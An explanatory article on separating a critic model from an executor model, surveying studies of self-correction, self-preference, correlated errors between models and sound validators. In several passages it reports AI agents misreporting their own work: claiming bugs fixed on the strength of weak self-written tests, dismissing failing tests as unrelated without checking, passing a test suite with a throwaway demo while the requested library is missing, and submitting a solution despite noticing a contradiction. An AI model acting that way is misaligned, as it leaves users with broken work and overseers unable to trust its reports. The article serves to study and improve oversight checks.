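# Separating the critic from the executor in AI systems: designing checks that block or revise a model's output

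## What it means to separate a critic from an executor

Separating a critic from an executor means having one component of an AI system check another's output before anyone relies on it. The executor is the model or agent that produces the output, such as a code patch, an answer or a translated page. The critic judges the output and can block it or send it back. Researchers also call the executor a generator, optimizer or actor, and the critic an evaluator, verifier, reviewer or judge. Developers use the design to catch ordinary errors, such as overlooking a case or misreading a request. A model that deliberately evades its checks poses a different problem.

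Suppose a function misbehaves only when it receives an empty list. A coding agent, meaning a language model that reads, edits and runs code by itself, overlooks the empty case and changes only how the function handles nonempty lists. It then writes a test that uses a nonempty list. The test passes, so the agent reports the bug as fixed, although the function still misbehaves on an empty list. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain why a patch can pass its test when both are wrong.

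They also show a real bug of this kind, in the web framework Django. The repair had to add a type check for an argument called `real_apps`. The first patch ran that check only if `real_apps` counted as true, so it skipped empty lists, which Python treats as false. A second agent had written a test from the bug report without seeing the patch. The patch failed that test, the repairing agent changed the condition to `is not None`, and the new patch passed.

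The agent that wrote the patch is the executor here. The critic is the agent that wrote the test, together with the program that ran it. The test is a deterministic check, which is ordinary program code, like a compiler or a format check, that always gives the same answer for the same input. A verdict is the critic's recorded result for one output. The verdict was "reject" for the first patch and "accept" for the second. A verdict can also be "abstain", if the critic could not judge or returned nothing usable. In ExecCritic, a crash in the test machinery counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

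The remaining part is the controller, an ordinary program that receives verdicts and decides by fixed rules what happens next. ExecCritic's controller submits a patch as soon as it passes. After a failure, the executor gets the test output and may revise the patch. If the fifth revision still fails, the controller submits it anyway. A patch that passes may still be wrong, because the critic can make mistakes. The critic makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one.

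*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents often finished a stage of work with their own tests passing but hidden tests failing. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed 73 software features in successive stages, with hidden tests run after each stage. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of the stages, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so an agent's own passing tests were almost no evidence that its code would pass the hidden ones.

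Part of the trouble is what agents choose to test. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes a task in which the examiners changed a mail-handling function so that it only returned zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for that function which asserted, among other things, that the result equals zero, and the test passed on both the working version and the broken one. Agents' tests in that benchmark mostly covered the case where nothing goes wrong, even though they looked thorough.

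### The evaluator-optimizer workflow

The looping form of the design is the evaluator-optimizer workflow, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, described in December 2024. In that guide a workflow runs models along a path that a programmer has fixed in code, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. In the evaluator-optimizer workflow one model call generates a response and another evaluates it and gives feedback, in a loop. Anthropic published working code the same month, in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024). Reduced to its steps, and with the names used here, it runs as follows:

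```
draft = executor(task)
attempts = [draft]

repeat:
    verdict, feedback = critic(task, criteria, draft)
    if verdict is PASS:
        return draft
    draft = executor(task, attempts, feedback)
    add draft to attempts
```

In the original code, the executor writes out its thoughts along with its answer, but the critic receives only the task and the answer. On each new round, the executor gets all its earlier attempts but only the latest feedback. The critic can return PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, and anything other than PASS starts another round. The code doesn't limit the number of rounds.

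In Anthropic's sample run, the task was to write a stack, a simple data structure, with three operations that each run in constant time. The critic called the first version "generally correct" and fast enough, but returned NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because it had suggestions about error handling, type hints and documentation. Its instructions allowed a PASS only if it had no further suggestions. A capable model can nearly always think of one more, so a loop with this pass mark and no limit on rounds may never end. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) told developers to set a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds before they start.

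The 2024 guide gives two signs that a task suits the loop: the executor's responses demonstrably improve when a human gives feedback, and a model can give such feedback itself. A developer can test these separately. If an expert's comments do not improve the drafts, the executor cannot use criticism, so no critic will help. If the expert's comments help but a model's do not, the critic is the weak part. Anthropic's examples of a good fit are literary translation, where a second reader can point out lost nuances, and searches in which the critic decides whether another round is worthwhile.

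Two papers from 2023 describe forerunners of this loop. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses to its unrefined ones 74.6% of the time, but its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The paper attributes the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, where ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an Actor, an Evaluator that scores each attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. The Evaluator sometimes had access to much more than the Actor's own opinion. On one question-answering test, it compared each attempt with the correct answer.

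### Why a model's check of its own answer is a weak defence

The simplest critic is the executor itself, prompted to review its own output. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again given that review, for at most two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA (questions that draw on several documents).

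The experimenters ran the procedure in two ways. In one, they used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures show the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop stopped by correct answers | Model decides, round 1 | Model decides, round 2 |
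|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so a difference of two points means little, but the overall pattern is clear. When the loop uses the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, a right answer can never turn into a wrong one, so the score cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random retries would raise it. Without the correct answers, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

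Huang and colleagues also objected to Self-Refine. One of its tasks was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and refinement had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they put clearer instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1. Some of a critic's apparent benefit can come from telling the executor requirements that its first prompt left out, so a developer should put the criteria in the executor's prompt before measuring what a critic adds.

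These results are old and come from models far behind current ones. Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

Two rates explain most of this spread. The recovery rate is the share of wrong outputs that become right after an intervention, and the disruption rate is the share of right outputs that become wrong. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on the reading questions had the same recovery rate, 35.0%. The small model's accuracy rose 25.5 points, even though 19.1% of its right answers became wrong, because most of its first answers were wrong. The large model's disruption rate was only 5.4%, but its accuracy fell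 1.1 points because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. So the more accurate the executor, the more likely an intervention is to lower its accuracy, unless the intervention improves as well.

Frontier models show some of the same instability. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave five of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 248 decisions from real research projects. In each, the model chose between an AI agent's original plan and a senior researcher's correction of it, then reconsidered twice without feedback. The models fixed 422 errors and introduced 302 in the first reconsideration, then fixed 264 and introduced 305 in the second. Mean accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, then fell to 42.3%. The study selected cases on which models' answers varied, so these results are weak evidence about everyday work, but they show that a model can choose the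 right answer and then switch to the wrong one when it reconsiders.

Other studies found that self-correction can help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On an expert-level multiple-choice exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions but spoiled 9.3%. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors on a second pass and spoiled nothing. But *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing one's own draft had opposite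 outcomes for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably because Claude had already done more checking on its first pass, which left less for a review to find.

"Cannot self-correct" is therefore too strong for 2026 models, but the reason behind the old result has held up better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models' revisions with new answers generated by the same models. On multiple-choice mathematics, revisions and new answers were statistically indistinguishable for four of five models, and the fifth got slightly worse. Human annotators under the same conditions improved from 83% to 88% on average. The main models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, though two GPT-5 models followed the same pattern. Without new information, a model that reviews its answer is effectively generating another one. This helps when errors are easy to see in the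 answer itself, as in the logic problem, but otherwise the check relies on the same judgement that missed the mistake the first time.

### What a separate critic can add

Splitting one model call into two fixes this only if the critic has something the executor lacked when it made the mistake. That can be a fresh view, extra evidence or a stricter standard, and a given critic may have only one of them.

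Showing a critic the task and the output without the executor's working helps it catch errors that the executor's reasoning led it to accept. In one of the Sci∏vot projects, an agent fitting a simulation of cloth had fixed four of six parameters at zero. The agent had never measured these values, but had carried them over from earlier runs until they looked like a rule, and it next planned a finer search over the other two parameters. Across the benchmark, the five models chose the better plan 55.8% of the time when they saw only the two plans, and 39.2% when they could also read the project record with the original agent's explanations in it. The record also made the input much longer, which can lower accuracy by itself, so the explanations may account for only part of the gap.

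Code review provides more direct evidence. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were less reliable at telling good patches from bad ones when the patch appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a new conversation.

A fresh view does not help if the critic would independently make the same mistake as the executor. If a bug report is ambiguous and both models misinterpret it in the same way, they will agree. Tao and colleagues note that ExecCritic's two agents are independent in what they see and what they may edit, but their errors can still coincide. A fresh critic also cannot settle a question when the text it is given does not contain the answer. In the empty-list example, a new critic might think of the empty case or might miss it as the executor did.

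Extra evidence means something the executor did not have or did not use, such as the output of a test run, a source document or a reference implementation. It catches errors that reading cannot settle. For example, running a patched function on an empty list shows whether it handles that case. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, warns that when code writes data and reads it back, the results will match even if the code is wrong. It recommends comparing the result with something the agent did not write, such as the Linux kernel. Older research was also most positive about outside evidence. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful self-correction on general tasks from a prompted model's own feedback, but good results wherever reliable outside feedback existed. In Anthropic's stack example, the critic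 had no extra evidence because it only read the code and nothing ran it.

Evidence covers only what somebody thought to check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents that could consult the test suite passed it with a throwaway demo, while the library that the user had asked for was dead code or missing. A test can catch a wrong return value, but it will not show that the wrong thing was built unless it was written to check for that. The system must also act on the evidence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that reports whether a cited web address works. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the addresses in the final answers were dead. GPT-5-nano called the same tool but proposed the flagged addresses again, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead. Reviewers also differ in how they respond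 to evidence. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites one study in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer good patches when given official test results, and another in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

A critic can hold the output to a stricter standard than the executor did by applying a rubric of written criteria and pass marks. Even if it knows nothing the executor didn't, it can catch work that stopped too early. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) documents a clear case, in which a model notices that a problem contradicts itself and reports a solution anyway. Claude Opus 5 was also inconsistent in rejecting such problems. Across four runs, it rejected between 12 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems. A rubric that forbids an accept verdict while a known contradiction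 stands would require the model to do consistently what it now does only some of the time.

In FeatureArc, agents ended 367 stages with one of their own tests failing, and in 321 of them they explained the failure as unrelated or already present. They had run the test on the original code to find out in only 23 of those 321 stages. Requiring that check would be an even simpler job for a critic, since it takes no special insight.

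A stricter standard cannot make up for missing knowledge. In FeatureArc, 45% of the stages whose tests exercised every acceptance criterion still failed the hidden tests, because a test can address the right requirement and expect the wrong result. A rubric line requiring tests of empty inputs would have exposed the bug in the opening example only if whoever wrote the test also knew what the function should do with an empty list. A critic with a stricter standard will also reject more work that was already right.

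## Choosing how independent the critic should be

A critic is statistically independent of an executor if it is no more likely to be wrong when the executor is wrong. Pairs of language models are rarely independent in this sense, but a developer can get closer by reducing what they share. From cheapest to most expensive, the developer can run the critic in the executor's conversation, in a fresh session of the same model, on a different model, or on a model from a different developer.

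### The same conversation

A review in the same conversation takes one more model call and no setup, but it removes none of the causes of error that the critic and executor share. The critic has the executor's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), can read the executor's reasoning, and receives the output as its own earlier turn.

A model can fail to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same wrong answer in either place. A model stopped without correcting "1 + 1 = 3" in its own turn, but replied that the answer is 2 when the user's message contained the same mistake. Tsui measured the gap by dividing the model's accuracy with the error in its own turn by its accuracy with the error in the user's message, then subtracting the result from one. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14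 open-weight models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui had planted those errors, and the models mostly had the knowledge to fix them. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a model misses some of its own errors because they are in its own turn, but it would miss most of them wherever they appeared. The effect is probably weaker in current models, because Tsui traced it to training data with almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway, and the data used to train reasoning models is full of such examples.

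### A fresh session of the same model

A fresh session requires a second call with the output pasted in. The critic no longer sees the conversation, including the executor's false starts and any sign that the same model wrote the output. In an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song suggested that this works because the model treats the output as someone else's, but did not measure that effect directly.

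A second session of the same model has the same weights, so it has the same gaps in knowledge and habits of interpretation. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same multiple-choice letter in most pairs of independent attempts, including on many questions that it got wrong. If a second session agrees with the first, that may only mean that the model makes the same mistake consistently.

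Another possible problem is self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own output above equally good work by others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, each including one the model had written. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own 73.5% of the time. Models trained to recognise their own text better also preferred it more strongly. On one of the two news collections, when the researchers swapped the author labels, both GPT models reversed their preference and chose the summary labelled as theirs.

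Later work attributes much of this self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is right, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured how much more often a judge votes for its own inferior answer than for another model's equally inferior one. They reran four earlier studies with this comparison. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, however. In one test, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than for another model's.

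Results for newer models are similar. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose sets of story elements from a fixed list and then score each other's sets, so that writing style could not reveal who had made a set. When the judges did not know who had made a set, self-preference disappeared after the analysis controlled for the quality of the sets and excluded two judges. Those two barely told the sets apart, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whoever had made it.

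*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found more bias in medicine, where judges ranked their own model's answers higher than other judges ranked the same answers. No physicians checked the answers, so some of the higher rankings may be deserved. In a critic that accepts or rejects single outputs, self-preference would cause extra false acceptances, which none of these studies measured. On this evidence, self-preference alone is a weak reason to pay for a second model, but it does justify the free step of leaving the name of the model that wrote the output out of the critic's prompt.

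### A different model and a different developer

A critic that runs on a different model from the executor has different weights, so it avoids repeating mistakes that come from the executor model's particular gaps. Two models from one developer may still share training data, training methods and even a common base model. Using a critic from another developer reduces this overlap, but a second supplier then sees the data.

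Choosing a critic from a different developer, rather than just a different model, adds a small amount of independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With accuracy held constant, sharing a developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard, where the average was 42%, and by 2.2 points on another, where it was 60%. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the first leaderboard. Different product names don't guarantee independence. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

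*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of using models as judges, recommends reserving one model family solely for judging. It warns that the bias may still persist, because different families train on much of the same text.

### Song's experiment with a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of these choices. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each artifact (150 in total): a factual error, a contradiction, a failure to allow for real operating conditions, a missing way to recover from failure and a missing function. Song then ran 900 review sessions, three for each artifact under each of ten conditions.

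In the results below, precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two into one score that is low if either is low. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Session | Original request visible | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Same conversation | Yes | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
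| Claude | Same conversation, second pass | Yes | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| Claude | Fresh, as a sub-agent | Yes | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude | Fresh | No | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | Yes | 24.0 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | No | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | Yes | 26.8 | 30.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | No | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | Yes | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
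| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | No | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

A fresh session of Claude scored 28.6% and a review in the same conversation scored 27.1%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 scored highest, though not significantly higher than the fresh Claude session. Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model as the critic is not enough to improve the review.

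Pairs of reviews gave the clearer result. In the first run, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain was 6.7 to 22.0 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

This could mean that different models notice different errors, or that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. To separate the two explanations, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from using different models and how much from GPT-5.4 being more capable.

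The overlap between reviews gives some support for using a different model as the critic. Of the errors found by at least one of two separate Claude sessions, 52% were found by both. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini Flash. It was 60% for a fresh Claude session and a review in the original conversation, so starting a new session did little to change which errors Claude found. Changing the model changed more of them, though part of that may only reflect how many errors each model finds.

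The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, the fresh Claude session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 37.2% at best. On tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real Claude feature or tool did not exist. Such false alarms will recur whenever the critic is older than the executor or trained on different material, and a developer can reduce them by giving the critic current documentation.

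The study has serious limits. It has one author, and the Claude reviews have no raw output to check. The session that ran the reviews also transcribed them into files, and Song dropped one run of same-conversation reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song regards the rest as unverified. The headline pair also came from a good run. Across runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The program that matched findings to errors partly used Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

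A deeper problem is that Claude planted the errors on purpose. A model can plant a factual error only if it knows the fact, so the test gives little evidence about errors that Claude makes because it is mistaken, where an outside model should help most. If a reviewer found one of Claude's accidental mistakes, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. Song also reanalysed existing data on responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 that contained errors, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer. A mixed pair found only 0.5 points more of the faulty responses than two reviews by the model that had written them, a difference indistinguishable from no gain. Those models are from early 2024 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

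### Why different models make the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, long before language models. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written independently from one specification. They ran each version on a million test inputs and concluded that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for this program. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, reported that the same versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input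 substantially more often than independence would predict.

The programmers shared no code, but they worked from the same specification on the same problem, and a problem can have parts that most people get wrong. An executor and a critic from rival developers can likewise make the same mistake when they read the same ambiguous request. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot simply assume that failures are independent. N-version programming is attracting attention again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap.

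Language models have far more in common than those programmers did. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Part of the reason may be that some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a critic needs to reject tempting wrong answers.

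A critic that checks an answer by comparing it with its own will falsely accept any wrong answer that matches. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy.

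The damage from shared errors depends on two things, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate with a formula. Suppose that two models judge the same false claims, and that they wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

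The first term is the share of false claims that both models would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share due to correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate critic reduces shared errors more than a less correlated one.

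Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models are paired matters much more than whether they come from different families.

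A developer should choose a critic first for its accuracy on the kind of work in question. If two critics are similarly accurate, the developer should prefer one made by a different company than the executor. The best way to compare critics' accuracy is to count how many of the executor's real mistakes each one catches.

Some errors will escape every candidate critic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), compared with only about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The same limit applies to adding more critics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

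### What to withhold from the critic

A developer can also make a critic more independent by showing it less, which requires no extra model calls. Each omission may remove an influence, but it also removes information the critic might need.

The strongest case is for withholding the executor's reasoning from the critic. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that answers questions about detailed images. The executor selects crops of the image that should settle the question. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, decides whether those crops are enough and, if not, suggests where to look next. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, the system answered 92.7% of 191 questions correctly when the critic saw the question, the image and the crops. When the critic also saw the executor's written reasoning, accuracy fell to 87.2%,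 below the 89.2% that the executor reached with no critic. The executor's explanations had led the critic to approve crops of the wrong thing.

The gap between 92.7% and 87.2% is only about ten questions, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. A single agent that followed the same steps of searching, checking and searching again, with its own reasoning in view, scored 85.9%. Sun and colleagues similarly found that models chose better research plans when they could not read the original agent's explanations. Withholding the reasoning does not help when the evidence itself is misleading. In one case, the LOCI executor mistook a dark box beside a telephone booth for a pillar box, and the critic made the same mistake when it looked at the same cut-out.

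Hiding the executor's steps from the critic also hides any errors in them. In *Trust but Verify*, a critic could catch a wrong sign or an invalid inference in a chemistry derivation without knowing much chemistry, because the fault was visible in the steps. If the derivation is part of the work, as in a proof or a financial calculation, the critic needs to see it, but the developer can leave out the executor's commentary on why the work is right. Such commentary is risky when the critic is weak. In the same study, the Gemini Flash-Lite critic raised objections but then accepted any reply that sounded confident.

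The executor's reasoning sometimes contains a fact that the critic needs, such as why an odd line of code is there. Without it, the critic may reject correct work. The developer can have the executor put such facts in the output, for example as a code comment with a link to the source, where the critic can check them.

A designer could also withhold earlier verdicts from later reviewers. Song describes a pilot in which reviewers worked in sequence, and the later ones, who could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them. The trial was small, but hiding earlier verdicts has little downside because the controller can still compare the verdicts afterwards.

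Withholding the original request is harder to justify. In Song's experiment, doing so barely changed GPT-5.4's overall score, which went from 32.3% to 32.1%, but its score on code fell from 37.2% to 29.8% and its score on presentation scripts rose from 15.4% to 25.8%. The two Gemini models scored two to three points higher without the request, though the gain for Gemini Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request examines the work on its merits instead of ticking off requirements. Song did not test any of these differences for significance.

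The experiment also leaves out the main drawback of withholding the request, which is that the critic cannot notice when the executor has answered a different question or built the wrong thing. The planted errors were faults in artifacts that otherwise answered their requests. Most critics should therefore see the request as the user wrote it, since the executor's paraphrase may already contain the misreading. A developer who can run two reviews could withhold the request from one of them to look for faults that a check against requirements would miss.

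## Giving the critic tests and other evidence the executor lacks

A critic that only reads a patch has to predict what the program will do, and it can get this wrong for the same reason the executor did. If the critic can run the program, it can see what the program actually does, though only on the inputs it tries.

How much a pass proves depends on the kind of evidence. Passing a sound validator, which never accepts a wrong output, proves the most, but such a validator can exist only where somebody has specified the problem completely. Passing a test suite proves only that the program gave the expected results on the suite's inputs. Tools such as a search engine supply facts, but the critic has to choose what to look up and interpret the results. A critic that only reads the output can't prove anything about behaviour, though it can address questions for which nobody has written a check.

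### Sound validators

Automated planning is a good field for measuring what a validator adds, because a program can check every answer exactly. In Blocksworld, a toy planning problem, a robot hand rearranges blocks into given stacks. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block. A program called VAL checks that each move in a proposed plan is legal and that the plan leaves the blocks in the required stacks.

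Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains. These were Blocksworld; Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and objects so that the words give no hints; graph colouring, where connected points need different colours; and Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Either GPT-4 or a sound validator judged each answer, and GPT-4 tried again after each rejection for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, GPT-4 answered the same question afresh up to 25 times without feedback, and the validator picked out any correct answer. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

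| Domain | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Validator says only "wrong" | Validator names first error | 15 fresh answers, no feedback | 25 fresh answers, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Using GPT-4 to check its own answers lowered the score in three of the four domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded correct answers and reached its round limit with worse ones. The validators never rejected a correct answer, so the loops that used them could not score lower than a single answer from GPT-4.

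The "no feedback" columns show that, in three domains, fresh guesses did about as well as guesses informed by the validator's comments, so most of the gain came from having a reliable way to recognise a right answer. Stechly and colleagues drew that conclusion for all their domains, but it fits Blocksworld poorly, where the score was 87% when the validator named the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong. A developer can find out whether detailed feedback is worth producing by comparing the loop with the same number of fresh attempts.

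A model's error rates as a judge can also vary widely between set-ups. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of wrong Blocksworld plans. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes another Blocksworld study in which GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans (84%) and rejected only one of 55 right ones. When a validator judged the plans instead and GPT-4 revised those the validator rejected, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

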